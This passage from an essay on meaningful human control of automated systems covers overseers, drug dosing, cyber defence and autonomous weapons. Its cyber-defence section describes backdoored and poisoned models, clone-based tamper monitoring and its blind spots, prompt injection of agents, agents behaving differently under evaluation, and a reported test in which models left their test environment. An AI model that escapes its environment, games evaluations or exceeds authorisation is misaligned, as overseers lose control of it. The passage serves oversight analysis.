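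They argue that foundation models make this worse. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, are trained on huge amounts of data, and people can adapt them to many tasks. They work at a speed and scale that people can't follow. They are also poor at recognising and reporting their own limits, which the dosing program needed to do to flag uncertain doses. The same request can produce different outputs, so an operator may not know what abnormal behaviour looks like. It is hard to design a screen that shows her enough about the model's state without overwhelming her. She may also feel less in control, and therefore less responsible.

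Tsamados and colleagues wrote in 2024 that foundation models lack reasoning and planning, which is now out of date. The other problems don't depend on that limitation. A model that plans better can also do more between human checks.

Their alternative is *human–machine teaming*, in which people and AI share the work and reassign tasks as circumstances change. The person contributes throughout, which they call "positive control". They list four requirements for such a team. Its members need a shared picture of the task and of one another's abilities. They have to tell each other about problems and changes of plan. They must be able to commit to a course of action, so that any departure is easy to notice. Over time, they should develop conventions that make their behaviour predictable.

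A small experiment supports the idea that active involvement helps. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people without medical backgrounds to play doctors in a simulated pandemic, with too few beds for all the patients. In one arrangement an AI agent gave advice, in another the participant assigned some patients to it, and in a third it handled every patient under instructions based on the participant's stated values. People felt more engaged and had more control in the first two arrangements, and their decisions followed the ethical guidelines more closely. They found the task less of a moral burden when the agent worked alone. These results suggest caution about relying entirely on instructions given in advance, although a simulation with 21 volunteers isn't conclusive.

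Tsamados and colleagues say little about one drawback of teaming, which is that somebody who helped to make a plan is less independent when she checks it. They expect an experienced team to be less prone to over-trust, but the code reviewers became more approving as they gained experience with AI agents. Reviewing code isn't teaming in their full sense, so this doesn't refute their claim. They also admit that the evidence for teaming is thin. Most of the 76 experiments in one review took place in laboratories, with simulated tasks such as computer games.

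Teaming suits work that takes hours and needs human judgement throughout, such as planning a patient's treatment. It helps little where a machine must act in milliseconds, and someone outside the team still needs to be able to stop the work. Tsamados and colleagues classify meaningful human control as a kind of supervisory control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven understand it more broadly, as something designers and regulators can also exercise. On their account, these criticisms of supervision apply to only part of meaningful human control.

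### What an overseer needs

Supervision can work only if the overseer has enough time, information, skill and authority, and a tested way to stop the machine.

The *time* a reviewer has depends on how soon a decision takes effect and how many others are waiting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations track the queue of requests, and add reviewers or pause less important agents when it grows too long. Low-risk actions that people can reverse needn't go to a reviewer. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that studies disagree about whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, so more time may not reduce it.

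*Information* has to help the overseer form her own view. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, and give reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. The pharmacist might write down the dose she would choose and then compare it with the program's. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for the riskiest doses.

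A machine's ability to direct a supervisor's attention matters as much as its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A hospital that compared only accuracy would miss this difference in staff time.

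*Skill* needs regular practice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends leaving some decisions to people to maintain their ability and their interest in the work. If the program does better than the pharmacist on the doses she decides herself, some patients will bear a slightly higher risk so that she keeps the skill to protect others later. The hospital should therefore choose cases in which a mistake is easy to reverse, or use simulations.

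*Authority* means that she can act on her doubts without asking permission from someone who isn't there. It also means that she won't lose her job over a reasonable intervention that turns out to be unnecessary. Without that protection, accepting the machine's output may be the safest choice for her career.

*A means of stopping* the system must work in practice and leave things in a safe state. Switching off a dosing program helps only if staff can immediately calculate doses by hand. Stopping an AI agent may also require cancelling its access to other software and reversing what it has already done.

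An organisation can test all five together using a method proposed in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which is to plant known errors in the normal flow of work and measure how many the overseers catch under an ordinary workload. The hospital would have to stop the planted doses from reaching patients. It should include dangerous errors as well as common ones, and count wrongful overturns, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The results would give the hospital its own values for *c* and *w*, which are better evidence than a training certificate. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, and this test would help show whether they can.

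### Leaving the better machine alone

If a machine makes fewer mistakes than the people who supervise it, there is a strong case for letting it work without them. In an early example, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for doctors who could use an AI model and 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Pairing the model with a doctor lost most of this advantage, and models have improved a great deal since then.

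The break-even condition is the general form of this point. A person who insists on reviewing a very accurate machine may feel responsible and careful while causing more harm than she prevents. Patients can reasonably object, since they suffer from her mistakes.

Defenders of control can reply that a system's average accuracy is little evidence of how often it will cause rare disasters. Suppose a trial of 10,000 decisions produces no disaster. If the decisions are independent and typical of later use, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A system that causes one disaster per 10,000 decisions on average would have a better than one-in-three chance of getting through such a trial without any. If it then made a million decisions a year, about 100 of them would cause disasters. Conditions can also change after the trial in ways that nobody tested.

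AI failures may also happen together if essential institutions share the same models, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They offer this as a conceptual point, without data. For example, doctors at 100 hospitals might make 1,000 dosing errors a year in total, or about three a day. A program shared by the hospitals might make only 500, but all on the night a faulty update reaches every hospital. The hospitals might be able to treat three overdoses a day but be overwhelmed by 500 at once.

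This is a good reason to worry about machines that nobody oversees, but it doesn't show that reviewing each decision would help. Someone who has watched a program get thousands of doses right will find it hard to notice the one that would kill a patient. If pharmacists in all 100 hospitals tend to accept what the program recommends, their mistakes will be correlated too. Replacing the program with human doctors would avoid the shared failure but cause more errors in an ordinary year.

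Control over the system as a whole is more promising. Someone who can see the total amount of a drug prescribed across all the hospitals might notice a sudden jump within minutes, even if no pharmacist would question an individual dose. People can also release updates to one hospital at a time, set a maximum dose that the program can't exceed, and keep a different method as a backup. These measures don't depend on constant attention to individual decisions, and they limit the damage from failures that nobody predicted. Security teams face a similar choice when they monitor automated cyber defences.

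The argument from preventing harm therefore supports some form of human control over most high-risk systems, but it can't justify making control an absolute prerequisite, because it treats control only as a way to prevent harm. If good evidence, including evidence about rare and correlated failures, showed that a system did less harm without human control, the argument would support running it that way. Such evidence is hard to get for a new system, so the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to remove human control.

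The dosing program might work best if nobody reviewed routine doses and a pharmacist checked the ones the program flags. Someone else would watch the totals and have the power to return every ward to manual dosing. The staff would rehearse that change often enough to do it safely at night.

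## Automated decisions in cyber defence

Human control is harder to keep in cyber defence than in a hospital pharmacy. An attack can spread faster than anyone can review it. The attacker may also have tampered with the software that is supposed to stop the attack, whereas any mistakes by the pharmacy's dosing program would be unintentional.

### From raising an alarm to striking back

*Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that AI can help defenders strengthen systems before an attack, detect and investigate intrusions, and respond automatically. The decisions involved differ greatly in how much harm a software error would cause. The table ranks five of them, roughly from least to most dangerous.

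| Decision | Can people reverse it? | Who suffers if it is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a possible intrusion | Yes, by closing the alert | Hardly anyone, unless the alert accuses an employee |
| Block an account | Usually within minutes | One person who can't work, perhaps at a bad moment |
| Patch a program | Usually, by restoring the earlier version | Everyone who uses the program, if the patch breaks it |
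| Isolate part of a network | The connection, yes; the effects, not always | Anyone who depends on that part, such as patients or a neighbouring network |
| Strike back at the attacker's computers | Rarely | Possibly bystanders, including people in other countries |

Isolating a network ranks as more dangerous than patching, even though a technician can reconnect the network in seconds. If a patient's heart stops while her monitor is offline, reconnecting the monitor does not help her. People should therefore check that they can reverse an action's effects before calling it reversible.

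The ranking also depends on what the software disconnects. Isolating a receptionist's laptop is a nuisance, but isolating an electricity substation could disturb a neighbouring country's grid. Balsillie Papers warns that the neighbour might see this as a hostile act, even though no person chose it at the time.

Striking back is the most dangerous automated response because attackers often work through computers they have taken over, so a counter-attack may hit another victim.

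### Trust and reliance

A year after the AI4People paper, Floridi co-wrote an account of how much control defensive software needs. Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019), in *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword*, describe three things AI can improve:

- **Robustness:** a system keeps behaving as expected even when it receives faulty inputs, for instance because software tests and repairs itself.
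- **Response:** a system defeats an attack by itself and learns from the result. It might also launch counter-operations.
- **Resilience:** a system withstands attacks, with AI helping to spot threats and unusual activity.

They consider it a strategic advantage that AI could respond to attacks without first identifying the attacker. This is also a serious danger in counter-attacks, since a defender who doesn't know who is attacking may not know whom the response will harm.

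Their main argument is about the difference between trust and reliance. To *trust* a system, in their sense, is to delegate a task to it with little or no control over how it does the task. To *rely* on a system is to delegate the task but keep some control, above all the power to end the delegation. A company that installs a security program and reads a monthly report is trusting it. If staff watch what the program does and can shut it down, the company is relying on it.

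Taddeo and colleagues think trust in AI for cyber defence is unwarranted. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Trust is justified only if people can estimate how likely a system is to behave as expected.
2. They base this estimate on how it has behaved in the past.
3. A system that somebody has tampered with may behave perfectly until the attacker wants it to fail.
4. People often can't rule out such tampering.
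5. So they can't make the estimate, and trust isn't justified.

The third premise has experimental support. In one study that Taddeo and colleagues describe, researchers trained an image classifier to misread any stop sign that carried a particular sticker, though it would have passed every test with ordinary signs. In another, researchers showed that adding 8% false data to a drug-dosing system could change the doses of half its patients by about 75%. An attacker can also keep the change in behaviour so small that nobody notices it.

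Testing can't show how an automated cyber defence system will behave in every case, because there are too many possible inputs to try them all. A long trial without a disaster is little assurance either, since an attacker can present the system with decisions unlike those in the trial.

Much of this applies to people as well. A bribed security guard may have a spotless record, but companies still trust their guards. Taddeo and colleagues could reply that a sensible company also has cameras and a supervisor, so in their terms it relies on its guards rather than trusts them. To that extent, the dispute is about the meaning of "trust". Ordinary software may also contain a hidden flaw, but experts can at least read it line by line, which nobody can yet do with a large neural network.

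Taddeo and colleagues write that delegation "can and should still occur", provided that somebody keeps control. This condition goes further than the decide-to-delegate model of 2018, because it requires somebody to watch the system as well as be able to override it.

But reliance does not amount to meaningful human control. If a team monitors a program closely and can switch it off, but nobody has considered which patients it might disconnect, the program fails the tracking condition.

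### The monitored clone

To make AI reliable enough for cyber defence, Taddeo and colleagues propose three requirements.

The first is *in-house development*. Suppliers should design and train their own models, and collect, check and store the data themselves, because outside services give attackers another way in. The second is *adversarial training*, in which AI systems attack one another so that developers can find and correct weaknesses. The third is *parallel and dynamic monitoring*, which means watching the system continuously once it is in use.

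To monitor the deployed system, the supplier keeps a clone, a second copy that runs under controlled conditions. The clone goes through regular mock attacks, and its behaviour becomes the baseline for judging the deployed system. A difference between the two may mean that somebody has tampered with the deployed system, so it triggers an alert whose severity increases with the size of the difference.

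The supplier also has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Suppose the software makes 100,000 decisions a day and differs from its clone on 0.1% of them for harmless reasons. If the threshold is zero, staff receive 100 false alerts a day and may soon stop reading them. If it is 0.5%, they receive none, but an attacker can alter about 400 decisions a day without setting off an alert, and one altered decision may be enough to let an intruder in.

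Taddeo and colleagues want suppliers to set the threshold case by case, according to the risk. They think a threshold of zero may work for systems that meet the first two requirements, because harmless differences should then be rare.

If an attacker corrupted the model before the supplier copied it, both copies contain the same flaw and will make the same mistake when given the same trigger, so comparing them shows no difference. The clone is good at revealing tampering that happens after the copy is made, but the first two requirements have to deal with earlier tampering.

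### Agents that organisations buy in

The first requirement is the hardest for today's AI agents to meet. A hospital can still buy its defences, because the requirement concerns how the supplier works. But a security company that builds its product on another company's language model doesn't meet it, since it neither trained the model nor collected the training data. Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, warns in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) that models trained elsewhere can bring "inherited compromise" and hidden dependencies. The agency recommends keeping a list of every model, data source and outside service in a system. It also suggests questions for buyers to ask suppliers, such as what happens if the AI fails and how to switch it off.

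A list of a model's ingredients is weaker protection than in-house development, because the buyer learns where the model came from but not whether anyone corrupted it. Taddeo and colleagues accepted that smaller businesses might meet their three requirements only in part, but insisted on all of them for national security and critical infrastructure. British policy falls between in-house development and buying finished products. In *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) ruled out protecting critical infrastructure simply by buying "off-the-shelf vendor solutions", and invited the leading AI companies to develop defences jointly with the government.

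The clone also works less well for agents built on language models. In May 2026, security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States published joint advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They point out that an agent may act differently even when given instructions that look identical, partly because such models involve chance. With a threshold of zero, these differences would make the clone raise alarms constantly.

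They also warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation. A clone tested in mock attacks might therefore behave better than the deployed copy, or just differently, and either would make it a poor baseline.

An updated version could compare only the actions that matter, such as whether each copy isolates a ward, and ignore differences in how the copies describe an intrusion. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest using several independent monitoring systems and having agents check one another. Monitors from different suppliers are less likely to share a hidden flaw.

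Even the controlled conditions need checking. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI's models left their test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the task's solution. This wasn't normal use, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. But an organisation that keeps a capable agent as a clone should have a way to stop the clone too.

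### What defenders allow machines to do

Automatic defence is already common, but most of it follows rules that people wrote in advance. Balsillie Papers distinguishes these rule-based systems from newer ones that take account of the situation within narrow limits, and from agents that choose their own response without approval. In July 2026 it still considered such agents mostly conceptual or at an early stage. In power grids, automatic actions typically affect only the flow of data, and a person must authorise any change to the switches and relays that protect the physical equipment.

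Research on more independent defensive systems goes back further. In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which machines found and patched software flaws without human help. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), who work at a US Army research institute, recount in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that the machines worked well only within the contest's rules. They find a similar weakness in many later systems. Most of these learn by trial and error in simulated networks, where they can see everything. Defenders of real networks have incomplete and delayed information, and a system trained on one network often needs retraining for another.

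These limits apply mainly to systems trained in simulations. Agents based on language models adapt more easily to new settings, but they can mistake text they are reading for an instruction. This is a serious flaw in a program that can disconnect computers, because an attacker can use it to influence what the program does.

Britain has the most ambitious public plan. On 7 July 2026, its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced a "Cyber Shield", in which some AI agents would look for weaknesses in important networks and others would defend them. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, fully autonomous repair of weaknesses doesn't exist yet, and the plan has no timetable. The organisations that own the networks would control the agents. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* adds that the owners would authorise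 the agents to make significant changes in real time. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the plan also includes automatically blocking known malicious websites and networks across the country. A mistake could cut off a legitimate service for everyone.

Official advice is more cautious than the plan. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that machines act alone only when the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible. A person should approve high-impact actions and any destructive recovery step, such as replacing current data with an older copy.

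The joint advice that CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, released on 1 May is stricter still. The agencies want organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive. They also say that the people who design or run a system, not the agent, should decide when it needs human approval. If an agent asks to delete records of what happened, a person should review the request before it goes ahead. This protects tracing, because investigators need those records to connect an outcome with somebody's decision.

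The NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*), after several incidents in which AI agents had done things nobody had authorised. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC wants the choice between keeping a person in, on or out of the loop to depend on what could go wrong. For riskier uses it recommends naming the people responsible for an agent. It suggests running agents first in office hours, when more staff are watching, and later at night or at weekends. Staff should always be able to halt an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access as well as closing the program.

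All this is advice rather than law. The agencies allow machines to take minor, reversible actions alone but want people to approve major ones. This leaves a gap for major actions that may be too urgent to wait for approval, such as isolating a hospital network during an attack.

### The case for letting machines act alone

Supporters of full automation base their case on the speed of attacks. Taddeo and colleagues cite a Microsoft study in which 60% of the attacks in 2018 lasted less than an hour. AI has since made attackers faster. According to The Record, the NCSC estimates that they can now find weaknesses in minutes instead of weeks. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an attack in which its own AI model broke into several networks with little human direction. Dotterrer and colleagues call it the first documented autonomous cyber attack. Jarvis argues that human bureaucracy is too slow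 to counter threats that move at machine speed.

There are also too many alerts for people to handle. If a large organisation receives 10,000 alerts a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes 333 hours, which would require about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. Most of them would spend the day closing false alarms, and they would be likely to miss real attacks as they got tired.

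Speed is a good reason not to require approval for every action, but it supports automation only where a few seconds matter, as when software has to stop malware from spreading. Seconds matter much less when someone is deciding whether to restore old data, and hardly at all when a government is considering a counter-attack. Jarvis's speech gives no figures on how well autonomous defences perform, so it makes a stronger case for faster defence than for any particular system.

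Software can reduce the number of alerts without having the power to act on all of them. Even a low error rate produces many mistakes across thousands of alerts. Suppose 10 of a day's 10,000 alerts are real, and the software classifies 99% of alerts correctly. If it isolates a computer whenever it classifies an alert as real, it will deal with nearly all the real attacks but needlessly isolate about 100 computers a day. That may be acceptable for office laptops, but not for equipment that keeps patients alive.

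An attacker could also exploit a fully automatic defence. Someone who worked out what makes the software isolate a network could use it to disconnect a hospital.

Another argument is that defenders who insist on human control will fall behind, because attackers won't limit their own use of automation. Dotterrer and colleagues take this worry seriously, but they also point out that one person with little equipment can launch an automated attack, while an automated defence has to fit safely into a whole organisation. An attacker's agent can fail a hundred times with little harm to the attacker, but when a defender's agent fails, the defender's own systems may stop working. Defenders therefore have a reason to give their agents less autonomy than attackers do, even if they need the same speed.

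### A hospital under attack

Consider a hospital with 2,000 computers, 60 of which carry signals from bedside monitors to the nurses. One night malware begins to disable the computers at random, one every two seconds. The defensive software detects it almost at once and could isolate the computers to protect them. But if it isolates one of those 60, the nurses may not see that a patient is in danger.

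The hospital could have set up the software in four ways:

- **Approval of each action.** The software asks an analyst, who takes five minutes to answer. By then the malware has disabled 300 ÷ 2 = 150 computers. About 3% of the hospital's computers serve monitors, so four or five of those are probably among the losses. Waiting doesn't keep the monitors safe.
- **A veto window.** The software announces its plan and carries it out after 30 seconds unless somebody objects. The hospital loses 15 computers. If nobody is watching, this is full automation with a delay.
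- **Pre-authorised action within limits.** The hospital has decided in advance which computers the software may isolate immediately, and for how long. For anything else, the software needs approval. The hospital loses very few office computers.
- **Full automation.** The software chooses any response it calculates to be best, including disconnecting the whole building. The hospital loses one or two computers to the malware but could lose sight of every monitored patient.

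Balsillie Papers describes pre-authorised action in more detail and calls its limits an "autonomy envelope". The envelope includes a list of permitted actions, a list of equipment the software must never touch, a time limit, and a safe state to return to if something fails. The software must also hand over to a person if the action has gone on too long, its confidence is too low, or the risk or the effect on outsiders is too great.

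The reason for having different limits for different computers is easy to state. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *A* the harm that immediate isolation would prevent if it is, and *B* the harm that isolation itself does. Isolation is worthwhile if

pA > B

For an office computer, *B* might be a hundredth of *A*, so the software should act even if there is only a 2% chance that the alarm is real. For a computer that serves a monitor, *B* might be half of *A*, so the software should act only if the alarm is more likely real than not.

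The monitors need a planned response of their own, although the limits would be simpler if the software were forbidden to touch them at all. Under such a ban, once the software had isolated the other computers, the malware could reach only the 60 monitors. At one every two seconds, it would disable them all in two minutes, three minutes before the analyst answered. The software could, for example, cut the links between each ward and the rest of the hospital, leave the monitors connected to the nurses' station, and sound an alarm so that staff check on their patients. This works only if engineers have built the network so that a ward can run separately.

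Applying the five principles to the four arrangements takes some interpretation, but the results differ clearly.

| Principle | Approval of each action | Veto window | Pre-authorised action | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Poor: 150 computers lost | Fair: 15 lost | Good: few lost | Good, unless the software disconnects too much |
| Non-maleficence | Few needless isolations, but the malware does more harm | A mistake takes effect if nobody objects in time | The limits cap the harm from a mistake | A mistake can affect every ward |
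| Autonomy | People keep each decision, but too late to use it well | People keep a veto they may have no time to use | People decide beforehand and can withdraw permission | People can only reverse the decision afterwards |
| Justice | Harm falls on the wards the malware reaches first | The same, but on fewer wards | Depends on whose equipment the limits protect | The software may sacrifice a few patients for many |
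| Explicability | The analyst can explain the decision and answer for it | Nobody may know whether silence meant consent | A written rule has a named author | The choice may be hard to explain or to answer for |

Pre-authorised action does best overall but is weak on justice. If the intensive care unit helps to write the limits and a small psychiatric ward doesn't, the rules may leave out equipment that the psychiatric ward depends on.

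More surprisingly, requiring approval for each action fails the tracking condition. The system, which includes the analyst as well as the software, must respond to the relevant reasons, and one of these is the need to stop the malware before it harms patients. A system that takes five minutes to respond is too late, even though a person makes every decision. The veto window does better, but it lets the system respond to the danger to monitored patients only if somebody can work out within 30 seconds which computers those patients depend on.

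Pre-authorised action can meet the condition if the hospital's list of equipment is correct. Suppose a nurse moves a monitor to a spare computer and nobody updates the list. The software would then isolate that computer as if it were an office machine, because it relies on the list. The hospital can test for this by moving equipment during a drill and checking whether the software detects the change.

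A fully autonomous agent might notice the change by recognising the signals from the monitor, and in that respect it could track better than a fixed list. But the hospital would need good evidence that the agent does this reliably, including when an attacker is trying to mislead it, and the agent's past record isn't enough.

Tracing depends on whether someone understands both the defence system and the hospital it protects. The analyst who approves each action may know a great deal about malware but nothing about the patients affected. If she isolates the wrong computer, she could easily become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure she had little control over. With full automation, the supplier understands the agent and the hospital understands its wards, but possibly nobody understands both.

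Authorising automated actions in advance lets people make the important decision when they have time to think. The security team can explain to a senior doctor what the software will do, and she can explain how it would affect patients. One of them should then know enough to approve the software's limits and answer for them. If each approves only their own department's part, no one answers for the whole decision, and tracing fails.

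The principles still conflict. Cutting off one ward might save the rest of the hospital, which beneficence favours, but it would put that ward's patients at risk for everyone else's sake, and justice may count against that. An agent that invents its own response might stop the malware sooner than any written rule, but nobody could explain its action until later, if at all. The 2018 paper doesn't rank the principles, so it doesn't resolve either conflict.

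They also leave open how to measure *A* and *B*. Someone has to decide how many disabled computers are as bad as one unmonitored patient, and whether harm the hospital causes by isolating a ward counts for more than equal harm from the attacker. Tracking requires the system to respond to both reasons but doesn't set how much weight each should have.

Nobody can settle such questions in two seconds. A hospital could settle them beforehand by rehearsing an attack with doctors and nurses as well as the security team, and timing how long each ward can manage safely without its monitors. It could also ask patients' representatives what they would accept, since they may well choose a different limit from the security team's.

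## Decisions to use force

The arguments from responsibility and from preventing harm are stronger for weapons than for most other systems, because the people killed by a mistaken strike never agreed to the risk and their deaths can't be reversed, whereas a hospital can reconnect a computer that its software isolated by mistake. But both arguments could still justify using a weapon that was accurate enough if somebody was accountable for it. Many opponents of autonomous weapons would reject such a weapon anyway, because they think it violates the dignity of the people it kills.

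### The argument from dignity

The argument has two premises:

1. A decision to kill somebody is permissible only if whoever makes it recognises the target as a person.
2. A machine can't recognise anybody as a person.
3. So people may not leave a decision to kill to a machine.

Sparrow defends the first premise, building on the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote him as saying that we have to acknowledge the personhood of the people we deal with, even in war, and that a decision to kill must be compatible with doing so. A soldier can meet this condition if she sees her enemy as a man with a life of his own and still believes she is justified in shooting him. Sparrow thinks that when an autonomous weapon attacks, in a sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

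The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies made a broader claim in its 2018 statement. It contrasted decisions about people with the automation of production, and held that it is "not appropriate to manage and decide about humans" as we do about objects or data, even if the technology allows it. This claim covers decisions about parole and welfare benefits as well as killing. But the group's demand is weaker than Sparrow's because it asks only that meaningful human intervention be *possible*, while Sparrow's argument requires a human to make the decision.

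The second premise is easier to accept, at least for weapons that armies might use soon. Software can label a shape as a person with great accuracy, but recognition in Sparrow's sense also involves grasping that this person's life matters and that this is a reason not to kill them.

One objection is that missiles and mines don't recognise anybody either. Defenders of the argument can answer that the person who fires a missile has chosen its target and can recognise the people there. Nobody chooses a mine's victim, but defenders can agree that mines are wrong for the same reason. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, so this isn't an unusual position.

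Artillery is a harder case because a gun crew that shells a position 20 kilometres away never sees the people it kills. Perhaps the crew recognises them as persons in a general way, by knowing that the shells will kill people and taking that seriously, but a commander who releases an autonomous weapon can do the same. Anyone who wants to separate the two cases has to say that a human must choose *which* people to attack. The gun crew chooses a place, whereas the weapon matches sensor data to a profile. That difference is real, but it is not obvious that it justifies forbidding autonomous weapons while accepting artillery as a routine part of war.

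The philosopher Susanne Burri rejects the argument. A lion isn't disrespectful to its prey, she argues, and neither is a robot that attacks an enemy soldier because of its algorithms. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this reduces a decision about a person's life to a check that the person is a legitimate target. A simpler reply is that the Romans who set lions on prisoners showed contempt for the prisoners even if the lions did not, and any disrespect in autonomous killing likewise comes from the people who delegate it.

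### Accuracy against dignity

The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that machines might obey the laws of war better than human soldiers, whose record is poor. Designers could program the machines to hold fire more readily, and the machines might hit their targets more precisely and wouldn't act from fear, anger or frustration. But Arkin didn't take success for granted, and warned of "daunting problems", including how to make machines good enough at telling targets apart.

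If the project succeeded, respecting dignity in Sparrow's sense could lead to more deaths. Suppose human crews in some campaign would kill 100 civilians by mistake, and autonomous weapons would kill 50. Insisting on human decisions would then result in 50 more civilian deaths. The families would take no comfort from knowing that a human had made the decision, especially since the crews didn't know they were attacking civilians and so hardly recognised their victims at all. A defender can rightly say that enemy soldiers have dignity too, and that sparing civilians doesn't settle what we owe to soldiers, but the civilians would still have a strong complaint.

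Amoroso and Tamburrini answer Arkin differently. A weapon with a better average record than human soldiers may still make disastrous mistakes that a soldier would easily avoid. Testers have tricked image-recognition software into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Because people and machines make different mistakes, it is doubtful that an army that removes human judgement is taking every feasible precaution to protect civilians. Those examples come from older software, but an enemy has every reason to look for new ways to trick it.

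However, this reply no longer relies on the distinctive claim of the dignity argument and is again about preventing harm. It is then open to the objection that a person who reviews a very accurate machine can add more mistakes than she removes.

The dignity argument is still the best candidate for a rule without exceptions, because better technology wouldn't weaken it. But its first premise rests on an intuition that many people don't share, or share only until they see its consequences. The argument also covers less than the general demand for human control, since there is no dignity objection to shooting down a rocket. An officer's approval wouldn't satisfy it if she saw only a list of coordinates, because she wouldn't recognise anyone either.

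Floridi et al. (2018) include human dignity under beneficence. They don't say that a decision to kill needs a human decision-maker, so Sparrow's first premise has to come from another source.

### When a person has to decide

Suppose a commander launches a weapon that circles over an area for two hours, looking for enemy radar to destroy. Her planners have checked that there are no civilians near any known radar. After 90 minutes, the enemy drives a mobile radar up to a hospital.

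Peter Asaro, a philosopher who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, would require a human decision close in time to each attack. An operator would look at the new target, see the hospital and call off the attack. This test fits the dignity argument better than the others proposed for weapons, and it handles late changes well. But the operator needs a radio link, which the enemy may jam, and there may be no time to decide about each incoming shell. Amoroso and Tamburrini object to any rule that forbids all autonomy, because it would ban defences such as Iron Dome that have so far caused little controversy.

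A decision close to the attack can also be too rushed to mean much, like a C-RAM operator's.

Mark Roorda argued in 2015 that NATO's targeting procedure can provide the necessary control before launch. People set the objectives, study the targets, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and impose limits on the attack. If they conclude that the weapon's effects will be lawful in that setting, nobody needs to intervene later. The Dutch government has defended a similar view, which it calls the "wider loop".

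Amoroso and Tamburrini think the wider loop has some value for *deliberate* targeting, in which planners know the target in advance. They find it largely unhelpful for *dynamic* targeting, in which the weapon pursues targets that turn up during the mission. In the example, the weapon would destroy a radar next to a hospital even though the planners did their work properly.

Johannes Himmelreich's account of a commander's control helps to explain why. She controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

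- if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations
- if she didn't give it, the outcome wouldn't occur in any of them.

A commander might have this control over an attack on a radar in an empty desert. Near a town, she can't be confident that the situation will stay similar to what she planned for. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that she should be even less confident if soldiers and several autonomous machines are interacting there. As with any machine that nobody can stop, planning is therefore enough only where little can change between the decision and the attack.

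### A different rule for each kind of weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the search for one rule that suits every weapon. They adapt Noel Sharkey's five-level scale of human control and allow the lower levels only in certain cases.

| Who does what | When the scheme allows it |
|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| A program suggests targets and a person chooses one | By default |
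| A program selects a target and a person must approve it | By agreed exception, for targets that people chose at the planning stage, or for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| A program selects and attacks while a person can veto | By agreed exception, for purely defensive systems that attack only objects |
| A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | Not at all, unless limits of space and time are so tight that the decision is really a person's |

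States would have to agree internationally on each exception and write it as an if-then rule. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a system only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, then a supervisor with a veto is enough. Features that make a weapon harder to predict, such as learning, circling for long periods or operating in a swarm, count in favour of the two strictest levels.

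In the radar example, a person would therefore have to pick the target herself or choose it from the program's suggestions. This gives the same protection as Asaro's rule, while Iron Dome can keep its faster arrangement.

Under the scheme, people must stop attacks on civilians when a weapon fails, be in a position where courts could hold them criminally responsible, and make life-and-death decisions themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini call the person who could be held responsible an "accountability attractor", which sounds uncomfortably like a moral crumple zone. Whether she is one depends on how much she can know and do. They want designers to give her understandable information about what the weapon is processing and why it proposes a target, and armies to train her in its limits.

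Some cases are hard to place on the scale. The British Brimstone missile can search a "kill box" marked by its operator and attack what it finds there. An earlier version could work only this way, which the Royal Air Force found incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so it had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not include the kill-box mode among the exceptions, because the missile seems to choose the target. But they count the decision as the operator's if she fires several missiles at one particular line of tanks and the missiles coordinate to avoid hitting the same tank twice, even though this differs little from searching a small box that contains only tanks.

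A more practical weakness is that the scheme depends on governments agreeing about exceptions to a rule that they haven't yet agreed to adopt.

### The American standard

The US Department of Defense uses a different phrase in its directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department introduced this wording in 2012 and kept it when it revised the directive in January 2023.

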